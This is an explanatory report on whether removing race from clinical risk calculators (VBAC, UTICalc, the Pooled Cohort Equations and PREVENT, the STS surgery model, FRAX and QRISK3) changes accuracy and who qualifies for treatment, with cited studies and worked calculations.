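Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens (2025), in *Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity*, compared trends across the United States before and after the revision in how many eligible women attempted a vaginal birth and how many had one. Neither rate changed detectably, either overall or among Black, Hispanic, Asian or white women. The estimated ratios of after to before ranged from 0.99 to 1.04.

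This doesn't contradict the interviews. If only some doctors used strict cut-offs, harm to their patients might not show up in a national average. Other doctors may have kept using the old calculator. In 2022, NewYork-Presbyterian, whose hospitals handle about 25,000 births a year, was still trying to find out whether its clinicians knew about the new one, according to *Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment*. But the finding makes it unlikely that the race term was a major cause of low rates nationally. *Racial, Ethnic, and Geographic Differences in Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery* found that the share of women with an earlier caesarean who gave birth vaginally rose from 10.0% in 2011 to 14.7% in 2021. The race-aware calculator was in use for nearly all of that period.

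Hikade and colleagues also report how often attempts succeeded after the revision. The last two columns convert their rates, and the old race terms, into odds relative to white women:

| Group | Attempts that succeeded | Odds relative to white women | Old calculator's multiplier for the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 77.2% | 1 | 1 |
| Hispanic | 75.0% | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Asian | 71.0% | 0.72 | 1 |
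| Black | 67.0% | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The national rates don't adjust for age, weight or earlier births, so the last two columns are not strictly comparable. Still, the old deduction for Hispanic women looks much too large, and the old calculator had no deduction for Asian women, who succeed less often than Hispanic women. The gap for Black women remains, and the new calculator includes no explanation of it or warning about it for Black patients.

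### The urinary infection calculator

About 7% of feverish children under two who come to American emergency departments have a urinary tract infection. Children this young can't say what hurts or produce a sample on request, so a doctor who wants clean urine quickly has to pass a catheter into the bladder. Catheterization is unpleasant and occasionally causes an infection, but an untreated infection can scar the kidneys.

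In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised doctors to count race among the risk factors when deciding which young children with fever to test for a urinary tract infection. According to *Race and Urinary Tract Infections in Young Children With Fever* (2022), the advice rested on two studies. In 2018 researchers at the University of Pittsburgh released UTICalc, which used similar risk factors to calculate a child's percentage chance of infection. *Development and Validation of a Calculator for Estimating the Probability* (2018) describes how they fitted it to 1,686 children from one Pittsburgh emergency department and tested it on 384 more. Compared with the academy's rule, UTICalc reduced testing by 8.1% and cut missed infections from three to none.

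UTICalc works in two steps. The first estimates the risk from the child's age, sex, circumcision status, temperature, race and any other likely source of the fever, and recommends a urine sample if the risk is at least 2%. The second adds the urine results and recommends antibiotics at 5%. The race term multiplied a Black child's odds of infection by about 0.38. Medical Algorithms' *Calculator of Shaikh et al* lists the first-step risks for girls and uncircumcised boys. In three of the eight combinations of the other factors, race alone decided whether the child was tested:

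| Child | Not Black | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Under 12 months, another likely source, below 39°C | 3.35% | 1.30% |
| 12 months or older, no other source, below 39°C | 4.21% | 1.65% |
| 12 months or older, another likely source, 39°C or above | 2.55% | 0.99% |

If these risks are correct, the old calculator applied the same 2% threshold to every child. It would also have missed a larger share of infections in Black children than in other children, because more of those infections were in children whose risk was just below the threshold. Among 1,000 Black toddlers in the second row, 16 or 17 would have an infection, and the calculator would recommend testing none of the 1,000.

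*Racial differences in urine testing of febrile young children* examined 734,730 visits to 26 emergency departments between 2009 and 2019, and found that doctors tested 23.4% of Black children and 31.7% of white children. Among those tested, 2.4% of Black children and 3.3% of white children had an infection. If doctors had required stronger signs of infection before testing Black children, one would expect the infection rate to be higher among the Black children tested than among the white children tested, though differences in how risk is distributed within each group can make this comparison misleading. Untested Black children did not return unusually often, which is somewhat reassuring, but return visits can't reveal infections that were never diagnosed.

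The gap in urine testing may have been closing before the calculator changed. Kyaw, De La Cueva and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in Urine Testing Among Febrile Children in US Emergency Departments*, found that testing of Black and Hispanic girls rose from 2002 and no longer differed significantly from that of white girls by 2021. But their estimate for Black girls in the last five years of the study is very imprecise, and the odds of a test could have been anywhere from less than half to nearly three times those for white girls.

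### Earlier infections and length of fever

The academy retired its guideline in May 2021. The Pittsburgh team had already tried a compromise, a 2020 version that kept the race term but alerted the doctor whenever race had decided the result. *Reassessment of the Role of Race in Calculating the Risk* (2022) pooled eleven studies to check whether the racial difference was real. The odds of infection were 2.44 times as high in non-Black children as in Black children. The ratio was 4.84 in the studies with the least risk of bias, though one would expect a smaller ratio there if careless research had created the difference. The team still removed race and added two questions, whether the child had had a urinary infection before and whether the fever had lasted at least 48 hours.

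| | With race (2018) | Without race (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Infections detected in the Pittsburgh data (sensitivity) | about 95% | 96% |
| Healthy children spared a test (specificity) | 35% | 35% |
| Children sent for a catheter in the Pittsburgh test group | 59% | 56% |
| Infections missed among 185 cases in Chicago | 12 | 6 |
| Black children among those missed | 10 | 2 |

The Chicago results come from *External Validation of the UTICalc with and Without Race* (Smith, Kshetrapal and colleagues, 2023), which matched children with a urinary tract infection to feverish children without one. The version without race missed eight fewer Black children and two more children from other groups. That shift is more striking than the net difference of six missed cases, which could partly be chance.

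The revision mainly changes who gets tested. Anderson and colleagues compared the old and new versions on 292 of the Pittsburgh children. Of 112 Black children, 27 gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one, a net rise of 20, or 18% of the group. Of the 180 other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one. Clay Smith, who reviews research for emergency doctors, quotes the same 18% figure from the developers, who expected the extra tests to find no additional infections. One reader of his review called this "insanity" because the tests are invasive. The Chicago data suggest that the developers were too pessimistic, but that study was designed so that half of the children had an infection, so it can't show how many extra catheters each extra diagnosis would take.

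Anderson and colleagues found that the gap in detected infections between the groups shrank from 44 percentage points to 14, although the first figure has a standard deviation of 34. Their finding that expected outcomes did not change significantly has two weaknesses. First, they valued each outcome by its bill, so a missed infection counted as another $900 emergency visit and $4 of antibiotics, while kidney damage and the discomfort of a catheter counted for nothing. Second, they used each version's own estimates to judge how many untested children were infected, so a calculator that underestimated the risk to Black children would also underestimate the harm of not testing them.

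In an earlier paper, *Measuring and Reducing Racial Bias in a Pediatric Urinary Tract Infection Model* (2024), three of the same researchers, Anderson, Shaikh and Visweswaran, tried three other versions designed to be fairer. None improved every fairness measure at once, as the impossibility theorems predict.

### How much the new questions explain

*Diagnosing Urinary Tract Infection in Young Febrile Children in the Emergency Department* (Kinlin, Gravel and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of the race-free calculator so far. The study followed 2,561 children at two Canadian hospitals, of whom 111 had an infection. At the 2% threshold, the calculator would have detected 96.4% of the infections, almost the same share as in Pittsburgh. Using it would have meant testing 1,719 children and missing four infections. The hospitals' doctors tested only 1,157 children and missed two. However, some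 infections in untested children may have gone unrecorded, because about a fifth of their families never answered the follow-up questions.

The Canadian figures also suggest why dropping race reduced the calculator's accuracy so little. Doctors had found no other source of fever in 76% of the infected children and 17% of the rest, and the calculator already included that question before race was dropped. The two new questions separate the groups much less. A previous infection was on record for 8% of infected children and 5% of the others, and the fever had lasted 48 hours in 59% of infected children and 56% of the others.

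A previous infection therefore multiplies the odds by about 1.7, and a long fever by about 1.2. Even if every non-Black child had both and no Black child had either, the combined ratio would be only 1.9, less than the 2.6 in the old calculator. Unless the two are much stronger predictors among American children, they can't explain the racial difference. The developers replaced race with clinical questions with little measured loss of overall accuracy, which is a good reason to prefer the new version, but they did not find out what race had been a proxy for. Kinlin and colleagues give no results by race, so it is still unclear whether a 2% estimate now means the same risk for a Black child as for a white one.

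One of the new inputs may also preserve some of the old racial disparity. The University of Pittsburgh's *UTICalc Version 3.0* uses a "parent reported or documented" history of infection. Because doctors tested Black children less for years, a Black child is more likely to have had an undiagnosed infection, and the calculator will treat that child as never having had one.

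## Heart disease risk scores

The standard American calculator for heart disease usually raised Black patients' scores, unlike the old childbirth and infant infection calculators, which lowered them and could keep Black patients from getting care. Because a higher score qualifies a patient for preventive drugs, removing race from the heart disease calculator could reduce treatment for Black Americans, who die of heart disease at higher rates than white Americans.

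### How ten-year risk decides treatment

Doctors can't tell which healthy people of 55 will have a heart attack, so they offer preventive drugs according to probability. The usual figure is the chance of a heart attack or stroke from clogged arteries in the next ten years. Statins, which lower cholesterol, cut that chance by about a quarter, so

benefit over ten years ≈ 0.25 × risk.

Treatment lowers a 12% risk by about 3 percentage points and a 4% risk by about 1. Its drawbacks, such as a slightly higher chance of diabetes, don't shrink in the same way for lower-risk patients, so guidelines set a risk threshold for treatment.

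The 2018 American cholesterol guideline recommended a statin for adults aged 40 to 75 with a ten-year risk of 7.5% or more, and called a risk of 5% to 7.5% borderline. People with diabetes or very high cholesterol qualified without a score. The 2017 blood pressure guideline recommended drugs for anyone with a reading of 140/90 or more. For people with readings between 130/80 and 140/90 and no heart disease, it recommended drugs only if their ten-year risk was at least 10%.

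### The Pooled Cohort Equations

Before 2013, American doctors mostly used a risk score based entirely on data from white people in Framingham, Massachusetts. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association replaced it with the Pooled Cohort Equations, partly to include Black adults. The data for the new equations came from 11,240 white women, 9,098 white men, 2,641 Black women and 1,647 Black men in five long-running studies (Khan, Coresh and colleagues, 2023, *Novel Prediction Equations for Absolute Risk Assessment of Total Cardiovascular Disease*). Each of the four groups had its own equation. Doctors used the equations for white people for everyone else, including Asian, Hispanic and Native American patients.

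All four equations have the form

risk = 1 − S^(e^(w − m)).

Here *w* is a weighted total of the patient's measurements, *m* is the average total in that group's data, and *S* is the share of people with an average total who went ten years without a heart attack or stroke. For a Black man who takes blood pressure medicine, doesn't smoke and doesn't have diabetes,

w = 2.469 ln(age) + 0.302 ln(total cholesterol) − 0.307 ln(HDL cholesterol) + 1.916 ln(systolic pressure),

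with *m* = 19.54 and *S* = 0.8954. HDL is the "good" cholesterol, and systolic pressure is the upper blood pressure figure. If he is 55, with a total cholesterol of 200, an HDL of 50 and a systolic pressure of 130, *w* is 19.62 and his risk is 1 − 0.8954^1.083, or 11.3%. The table compares this with the results for other people with identical measurements. The last column uses PREVENT, the race-free replacement, and assumes an eGFR of 90.

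| | White equation | Black equation | PREVENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 6.7% | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Woman | 3.0% | 5.7% | 2.8% |

Under the 2018 guideline, the Black man qualified for a statin and the white man was borderline.

Because the equations are separate, the effect of race varies with the other inputs. If neither man took blood pressure medicine, the Black man's risk would be 6.9% and the white man's 5.7%, a much smaller gap. For some patients, the equation for white men gives the higher risk. A 45-year-old smoker with a total cholesterol of 280, an HDL of 35 and an untreated blood pressure of 120 has a risk of 13.0% by that equation and 7.7% by the one for Black men. It's hard to think of a biological or social reason for such a large reversal. Some of the reversal is probably noise, because the data included only 1,647 Black men.

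The equations also overestimated risk for nearly everyone. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026) reports an overestimate of 40–80% in present-day populations. Americans now smoke less, have lower cholesterol and take more blood pressure drugs than when the original studies recruited their participants.

In 2018, researchers revised the equations using newer data but kept race as an input. Horsfall and colleagues report that the revised equations predicted risk much better, especially for Black Americans, and narrowed the differences between Black and white patients in estimated risk and statin recommendations. The American Heart Association later built a new tool without race.

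### PREVENT

The American Heart Association published the PREVENT (Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events) equations in 2023. Their developers fitted and tested them on 46 datasets covering 6.6 million adults. Much of the data came from ordinary medical records. The people in the data used to fit the equations were 13% Black, 5% Hispanic and 3% Asian, according to *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*.

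PREVENT has one set of equations for women and one for men. The inputs are age, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes, smoking, current use of statins or blood pressure drugs, and kidney function, estimated with the race-free 2021 eGFR equation. The Pooled Cohort data had included too few people with badly damaged kidneys for kidney function to be useful. PREVENT also predicts heart failure, alone or combined with heart attack and stroke, and gives 30-year risks for people under 60. Doctors can add two laboratory tests and a social deprivation index for the patient's ZIP code.

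Before fitting the equations, Khan and colleagues decided to leave out race. They argue that a race term can lead people to think a difference is biological and can't be changed, when racism and living conditions cause it. This argument is about how people will interpret the tool, so no one can refute it with accuracy figures. The researchers also wanted to avoid underestimating risk in groups that already get too few preventive drugs, so they checked the equations separately in Black participants.

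They report a calibration slope of 1.11 for Black participants, which they consider good. A slope of 1 means that actual risk rises by one point for each point of predicted risk. A higher slope suggests that the tool underestimates risk and a lower one that it overestimates it. But that figure is for the combined outcome, including heart failure. Statin decisions depend on heart attack and stroke alone, for which Diao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility*, quote these slopes from PREVENT's validation data:

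| | Black adults | White adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| PREVENT | 1.26 | 1.06 |

The old equations were off by about half, with similar errors for Black and white patients. PREVENT is much better calibrated for both groups, but its calibration differs more between them. If actual risk is roughly the calibration slope times the score, a PREVENT score of 5% means a risk of 6.3% for a Black patient and 5.3% for a white patient.

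Other researchers have confirmed the overall improvement. *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues, 2024) found that PREVENT predicted deaths better than the old equations in data representing 173 million Americans. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) tested PREVENT on 361,778 primary care patients, a third of them Asian or Hispanic, and found that it outperformed the old equations overall and across racial and ethnic groups.

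### What lower scores would do at the old thresholds

PREVENT gives nearly everyone a lower score, so many people would no longer qualify for treatment if the old thresholds were kept. Diao and colleagues used a national health survey of 7,765 adults to estimate how many. They counted everyone already taking a drug as eligible.

| Group | Eligible for statins, old equations | With PREVENT | Change in percentage points |
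|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 49.1% | 39.2% | −9.9 |
| White | 44.9% | 36.9% | −8.0 |
| Asian | 36.6% | 30.0% | −6.6 |
| Hispanic | 35.9% | 30.7% | −5.1 |
| All adults aged 30–79 | 43.7% | 36.1% | −7.6 |

Some 14.3 million adults would lose eligibility for statins, including 9.9 million white and 2.05 million Black adults. For blood pressure drugs, 2.62 million would lose eligibility (2.0% of Black adults and 1.4% of white adults). HealthDay's *Fewer Adults Eligible for Statins With PREVENT Equations* summarises a separate study, which projected that the number of adults eligible for statins would fall from 45.4 million to 28.3 million.

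Diao and colleagues estimated that the changes could lead to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years. Most of that figure comes from a short calculation. Only 40.5% of people who should take a statin do, so 14.3 million lost recommendations mean 5.78 million fewer people on the drug. Their typical ten-year risk is 5.3%, and a statin would prevent a quarter of their heart attacks and strokes:

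5.78 million × 0.053 × 0.25 ≈ 77,000.

Lost blood pressure treatment accounts for nearly all the rest. With fewer people taking statins, there would also be 57,800 fewer new cases of diabetes. About 75 people in this group would have to take a statin for ten years to prevent one heart attack or stroke, and one in a hundred would develop diabetes because of it. Many people would take the statin, since a heart attack is usually worse than a diagnosis of diabetes, but declining it isn't obviously a mistake.

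The study found similar rates of extra heart attacks and strokes in Black adults (0.062%) and white adults (0.065%), although Black adults lost eligibility more often. This finding is weaker than it looks because the researchers treated the tool's own scores as the true risks. Multiplying by the calibration slopes would raise the rates to roughly 0.078% for Black adults and 0.069% for white adults.

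### How much of the change is due to race

Most of the projected fall in eligibility comes from the newer data used to build PREVENT. People in those data have fewer heart attacks and strokes, which lowers everyone's score. News reports often attributed the fall to the removal of race, but 9.9 million White patients would also lose eligibility, and they never received the Black equation's higher scores.

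Comparing the fall in Black adults' scores with the fall among all adults roughly separates the two effects. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ASCVD Risk Estimates Using the PREVENT Equations* (2024), average estimated risk in one national sample fell from 8.0% to 4.3% among all adults and from 10.9% to 5.1% among Black adults. A proportional fall would have left Black adults at 5.9%, so about 5.0 points of their 5.8-point drop match the general trend and 0.8 points exceed it. The pattern is similar for eligibility, which fell by 9.9 percentage points among Black adults and 8.0 among white adults, so about a fifth of Black adults' loss was beyond that of white adults.

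These figures only estimate the race term's share, because Black and white adults also differ in age and blood pressure, and PREVENT changed other inputs at the same time. A cleaner test would fit the new equations to the same data with and without race. The averages also don't show the large effects on some people. The Black man's score in the worked example falls from 11.3% to 3.8%. If it had fallen by the same proportion as the white man's, it would be 6.4%, so about a third of his drop comes from losing the separate equation.

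The distinction affects the remedy. If scores fall for everyone because the old ones were too high, a guideline committee can lower the threshold. But if two patients who used to have different scores now have the same one, lowering the threshold can't restore the difference.

### The 2025 and 2026 guidelines

The two heart organisations adopted PREVENT for blood pressure in 2025 and for cholesterol in March 2026, and moved the thresholds both times.

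The risk threshold for blood pressure drugs fell from 10% to 7.5% for people with readings between 130/80 and 140/90, and it now applies to a combined risk that includes heart failure. People below the threshold also qualify if three to six months of changes in diet and exercise don't bring their pressure down. In *Shifting Thresholds*, Metlock, Nriagu and colleagues (2026) compared eligibility under the old and new guidelines. Spitz and colleagues, whose team shares several members with theirs, describe the net change as minimal.

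The cholesterol guideline changed much more. It covers ages 30 to 79 instead of 40 to 75 and has two levels of recommendation. Class 1, the stronger, applies at a ten-year risk of 5% or more. Class 2, under which a statin is reasonable but more optional, starts at 3%. Class 2 also covers people aged 30 to 59 with a 30-year risk of at least 10%, or with moderately high LDL ("bad") cholesterol. Patients with chronic kidney disease or HIV now qualify without a risk score.

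Epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026) describes 3% on the new scale as roughly equal to 7.5% on the old. That fits Diao and colleagues' finding that PREVENT scores are about 0.43 times the old ones, which would convert 7.5% to 3.2%. The stronger recommendation therefore starts at a higher actual risk than before.

Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, separated the two changes behind the Class 1 recommendation. Switching calculators removed 10.4 million adults, and lowering the threshold from 7.5% to 5% brought back 7.4 million, for a net loss of 3.0 million. Counting Class 2 as well, 20.8 million more adults qualify than before. The changes by group, in percentage points, are:

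| Group | Class 1 only | Including Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −4.3 | +6.2 |
| White | −1.5 | +12.5 |
| Hispanic | −1.1 | +12.1 |
| Asian | −0.9 | +11.0 |

The lower threshold offset most of the general fall in scores but not the extra fall among Black adults. At the old threshold, about a fifth of the loss among Black adults was in excess of the loss among white adults. In the Class 1 column, the excess is about two-thirds of the loss among Black adults. Black race was still associated with losing a recommendation after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, smoking, kidney function and other factors, so the missing race term is the most likely explanation for the excess.

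Bartelt, Higgs and colleagues (2026), in *New 2026 Hyperlipidemia Guideline Expand Treatment Eligibility from 41% to 55%*, applied the old and new guidelines to the records of 21 million Americans, using the 3% threshold. Only 0.6% lost eligibility for treatment under the new guideline, but 47.5% of those who did were Black, compared with 11.6% of all patients. These figures imply that about 2.4% of Black patients and 0.4% of white patients lost eligibility. Far more patients gained eligibility than lost it in every group, but the share of Black patients who were eligible rose by 8 percentage points, compared with 15 for white patients.

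The gain was smaller among Black adults partly because a larger share of them already qualified under the old rules. It doesn't show that they now get less treatment than they need. But the new guideline expands treatment more among white adults, who have lower death rates from heart disease.

Estimates of the total expansion in statin eligibility vary. *More than half of U.S. adults now qualify for statins* (University of Michigan, 2026) gives 21.5 million adults, and *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (American College of Cardiology, 2026) gives nearly 25 million. Spitz and colleagues give only 11.2 million, but their sample represents 77.8 million adults, less than half the 180 million in the analysis by Diao and Buckley's team. As a share of adults, the increase that Spitz and colleagues report is larger (14.5 percentage points).

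The 30-year criterion accounts for about two-thirds of new eligibility in the analysis by Spitz and colleagues. It also has the weakest direct evidence. Timothy Anderson, a member of the guideline committee, told the University of Michigan that no randomised trials have followed low-risk people for 30 years. According to a summary by HCPLive (2025), the ten-year benefit of a statin is less than 2 percentage points for people with a ten-year risk of 3% to 5%.

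When a score leaves doctors unsure, they can look for disease directly with a CT scan that shows how much calcium has built up in the arteries of the heart. Khan and colleagues write that such tests can reliably reclassify risk in every group if doctors use them equitably. Like cystatin C in kidney testing, the scan replaces a guess based on group membership with a measurement of the patient. It costs more than a blood test and would help Black patients only if doctors offered it to them as often as to others.

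### Deprivation as a substitute

If poverty and poor neighbourhoods explain the racial difference in risk, a model could use those factors instead of race. Khan and colleagues cite research on young adults in which neighbourhood, income, behaviour and psychological stress accounted for nearly all of the Black–white difference in new cases of diabetes, with similar findings for early heart disease.

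PREVENT's optional index captures much less than that research did. It gives everyone in a ZIP code the same value, and *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* notes that the developers had the necessary data for only a subset of participants. Suppose, hypothetically, that living in a deprived area raised risk by 25%, and that Black adults were 30 percentage points more likely than white adults to live in one. Adding the index would then raise Black adults' average score by about 7% relative to white adults'. The calibration slopes suggest a gap of about 19%, so more than half of it would remain. A strong link between deprivation and heart disease therefore isn't enough to make the index a full replacement for race.

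One advantage of the index over a race term is that it raises the score of a poor white patient in a deprived town without changing that of a wealthy Black patient in a rich suburb. But it can misestimate risk for people whose circumstances differ from their neighbours', and some patients dislike having their address affect their score.

### Britain keeps both

Britain's National Health Service uses QRISK3, a ten-year risk score that Julia Hippisley-Cox and colleagues published in 2017. It includes the patient's ethnicity, in nine categories, and the Townsend score, a measure of deprivation by postcode. Doctors offer a statin when the risk is 10% or more.

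Hippisley-Cox's team included deprivation in the first QRISK in 2007 because the Framingham score tended to underestimate risk in deprived areas, which could widen health inequalities. They added ethnicity in 2008 to make the estimates more accurate for minority groups. They argued that including both made the score fairer and better at finding people at high risk, and that leaving out ethnicity would mean missing disease, especially in South Asian patients.

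The size of the ethnicity terms supports that concern. QRISK3 gives a Pakistani man about 1.6 times the risk of a white man with the same deprivation score, smoking history and medical conditions. PREVENT gives both men the same score, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the score may underestimate risk in South Asian Americans. The 2026 American guideline addresses this outside the formula by listing "higher-risk ancestry" among the factors that can favour treatment when the decision is borderline. Ethnicity can therefore still affect who gets a statin in the United States, but each doctor decides how much weight to give it.

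Britain's QRISK3 multiplies a Black African man's risk by about 0.67 and a Black Caribbean man's by about 0.70, whereas the American Pooled Cohort Equations usually raised a Black man's risk. The two tools adjust for different variables, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But a fixed biological effect of being Black would be unlikely to raise risk in one country and lower it in the other. Migration history, diet, income and access to care are more plausible explanations for the difference.

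QRISK3 relies on British general practice records from a very large and broadly representative population, but Horsfall and colleagues describe concerns about how completely and consistently practices record information. In 2024 Hippisley-Cox and colleagues published a successor, QR4, which keeps ethnicity and deprivation as inputs and adds conditions such as chronic lung disease, several cancers and learning disability.

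## Surgery, fracture, cancer and diabetes tools where removing race may cost accuracy

Adibi and Sadatsafavi write that two professional societies have refused to remove race from their calculators, one for heart surgery and one for fractures. By their account, both societies objected that removing it would reduce accuracy mainly for underserved patients. For fractures, an international foundation refused to remove race, but the American bone society recommended removing it.

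### The surgeons' calculator

The Society of Thoracic Surgeons' calculator predicts a patient's chance of dying or having a serious complication after a heart operation. Surgeons use it to advise patients, and the society uses similar models to compare hospitals. In the bypass example from Vyas and colleagues, the race term raised a low-risk patient's predicted chance of dying from 0.492% to 0.586%.

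The average gap in predicted risk between Black and white patients is wider than the race input alone would make it, because Black patients also have more of the illnesses that the models count. *Racial disparity in cardiac surgery risk and outcome* (2020) covered 23,094 patients in Maryland, for whom the society's models predicted a death rate of 3.0% among African American patients and 2.3% among white patients. Diabetes was more common among the African American patients, which would raise their estimates even in a model that left out race.

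Suppose the old race term in the society's bypass model was correct, the other inputs couldn't replace it, and the society refitted the model without race. If 16.3% of patients were Black, as in Maryland, both patients in the example would get an estimate of about 0.507%. That is 3% too high for the white patient and 13% too low for the Black patient. The errors cancel over all patients, so the smaller group has the larger error per patient. In this sense the loss of accuracy is disproportionate, as the society argues.

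For a single low-risk patient, an error of less than one death per 1,000 operations is unlikely to change anyone's decision. The error matters more when the society compares hospitals. Suppose the true death rate is 2.4% for Black patients and 2.0% for white patients with the same recorded illnesses. If a hospital operates on 1,000 Black patients and 24 die, its result matches the race-aware model's prediction. A race-free model fitted to Maryland's mix of patients would predict about 21 deaths, so the hospital would look 16% worse than average.

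Whether that is unfair depends on why the rates differ. If the hospital's patients are sicker in ways the records don't show, a model without race makes its care look worse than it is, and surgeons may become wary of operating on Black patients. If the hospital gives worse care, the race term hides this by treating the extra deaths as expected. A race term fitted to national data also averages over good and bad hospitals. If Black patients more often have surgery at bad hospitals, the term overstates the risk for a Black patient at a good one.

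The society kept the race term. Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite a comment that Thomas MacGillivray submitted on its behalf to the federal review of clinical algorithms in March 2023. Calibration is a good reason to keep race when advising patients, provided the term is still accurate. It is a weaker reason when comparing hospitals, where the society could publish results with and without the term.

### How FRAX uses race

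FRAX, which a centre at the University of Sheffield released in 2008, estimates a person's ten-year chance of a major fracture (hip, wrist, upper arm or spine) and, separately, of a hip fracture. A doctor enters the patient's age, sex, height, weight, habits and fracture history, and a bone density reading if available. The Sheffield team adjusts each country's version to local fracture and death rates. It has never published the underlying algorithm, according to *Management of postmenopausal osteoporosis*.

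FRAX has four versions for the United States. *Fracture Prediction from FRAX for Canadian Ethnic Groups* (Leslie, Morin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Black, Asian and Hispanic versions apply fixed correction factors to the white version. The table compares these factors with the relative fracture rates that *Racial and ethnic difference in the risk of fractures* found by pooling American studies.

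| Group | FRAX multiplier, women | FRAX multiplier, men | Fracture risk relative to white people |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Asian | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Hispanic | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The pooled rates support lowering the estimated fracture risk by a large amount for Black and Asian patients, and by less than FRAX does for Hispanic patients. In the same data, American Indians, whom FRAX leaves out, had a 20% lower risk than white people.

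American doctors usually start with a bone density scan. It produces a T-score, the number of standard deviations between the patient's bone density and that of an average young white woman. Guidelines recommend drugs for postmenopausal women with a T-score of −2.5 or lower. For those between −1 and −2.5, they recommend drugs if FRAX estimates at least a 20% chance of a major fracture or at least a 3% chance of a hip fracture.

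*Race-specific FRAX models are evidence-based and support equitable care* (Kanis, Harvey and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 65-year-old woman with a T-score of −2.5 and no other risk factors. Her chance of a major fracture is 18% if she is white and 7.5% if she is Black. She qualifies for drugs in either case because of her T-score. Kanis and his co-authors, who wrote for the International Osteoporosis Foundation, therefore think critics are wrong to blame FRAX. In their view, the T-score rule treats the groups unequally, since it gives Black women drugs at a much lower risk and so for less benefit.

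### What the task force found

*The American Society for Bone and Mineral Research Task Force* (2024), a report by Sherri-Ann Burnett-Bowie and colleagues, found little justification for the race adjustments and recommended replacing the four versions with one for the whole population. The evidence was limited to six studies, all of women, from two cohorts, one more than 80% white and the other more than 99% white.

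In 64,739 of the younger women, FRAX without bone density predicted major fractures barely better than chance. Its C-statistic was 0.53 for Black women and 0.57 for white and Hispanic women. Kanis and colleagues replied that a narrow age range always lowers this statistic, because age is a strong predictor of fracture. In a study of people aged 68 to 80, they found values of 0.692 for Black participants and 0.700 for white participants.

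As with the lung equations, measures of how well the tool ranks Black women by risk can't show whether to include race, because multiplying every Black woman's estimate by 0.43 leaves their order unchanged. The relevant test is calibration, which compares predicted risk with the rate actually observed.

On that test the race-specific versions do fairly well. Kanis and colleagues quote the review behind the task force's report, in which the number of hip fractures was mostly 80% to 90% of what FRAX predicted, with similar ratios across groups. Their own data on people aged 68 to 80 also support the race-specific versions. Of the white participants, 22% had a major fracture (392 of 1,775), compared with 10% of the Black participants (123 of 1,268). The ratio of the two rates is 0.44, almost exactly the multiplier for Black women, though the figures include men and don't adjust for other risk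 factors.

A single version for all races would lose much of this calibration. If 75% of the women it covered were white, 10% Black, 10% Hispanic and 5% Asian, the average estimate would be 0.87 times the white one. The 65-year-old in the example would then get an estimate of about 16% whatever her race. Her actual risk would be 1.15 times that estimate if she were white, and less than half of it if she were Black.

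Some critics think the current versions of FRAX already underestimate fracture risk in non-White patients. Reid, Selvan and colleagues write that the tool does so "systematically". *Task Force Report Identifies Lack of Diversity in Research Data* (2024), an ASBMR press release, advises doctors to tell Asian, Black and Hispanic patients that their risk may be higher than the calculator shows. Most of the outcome data suggest otherwise. *Performance of FRAX in Predicting Fractures in US Postmenopausal Women* (Wu, Xiao and Xu, 2020) found that FRAX overestimated the risk of major fractures, with the largest error in women with few genetic risk variants. Among the Asian women in that group, FRAX predicted 3.5 times as many fractures as occurred.

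Unequal care could still distort the fracture counts. Nearly everyone who breaks a hip goes to hospital, so poor access to care is unlikely to leave half of Black women's hip fractures uncounted. Spine fractures are easier to miss, and if doctors order fewer scans for Black women, they will find fewer of these fractures.

The task force had a stronger case about categories. *Comparison of FRAX Scores of Southern California Females of Mexican Descent* reports that fracture rates among Hispanic Americans are up to three times as high on the west coast as on the east coast, so a single multiplier of 0.53 can't be right in both places. Mayer, Keevil and Hansen (2022), in *Concerns about Race and Ethnicity*, argue that a good model must formally incorporate each important variable into its statistics, which is not the same as multiplying white women's estimates by a fixed ratio.

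Kanis and colleagues respond that a risk factor only has to predict consistently, whatever its cause. Patients understate how much alcohol they drink, for example, but their answers still help to predict fractures. Kanis and colleagues also point out that white Americans' risk of a hip fracture is 2.33 times that of Black Americans, while women's risk is only 1.65 times that of men. By the task force's logic, they say, FRAX should drop sex first. The comparison shows how much race helps to predict fractures, but it doesn't answer the objection about categories, because fracture rates seem to vary far more within "Hispanic" or "Asian" than between men and women.

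### A country without the race term

Canada's version of FRAX has never included race, so it shows how a single calculator performs across racial groups. Leslie and colleagues followed 68,907 white, 1,910 Asian and 356 Black women in Manitoba who had had a bone density scan. Among women with the same FRAX score, Asian women had major fractures at a little under half the rate of white women, and Black women at a little over half. Asian women had hip fractures at about a sixth of the white rate, and no Black woman broke a hip. The Canadian calculator therefore substantially overestimated the risk for both groups.

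The American race-specific versions accounted for 86% of the gap in major fractures for Asian women and 92% for Black women. The figure for Black women is very uncertain because it comes from only about 11 fractures. For hip fractures in Asian women, the American version accounted for 40% of the gap, so even halving the estimate did not close it.

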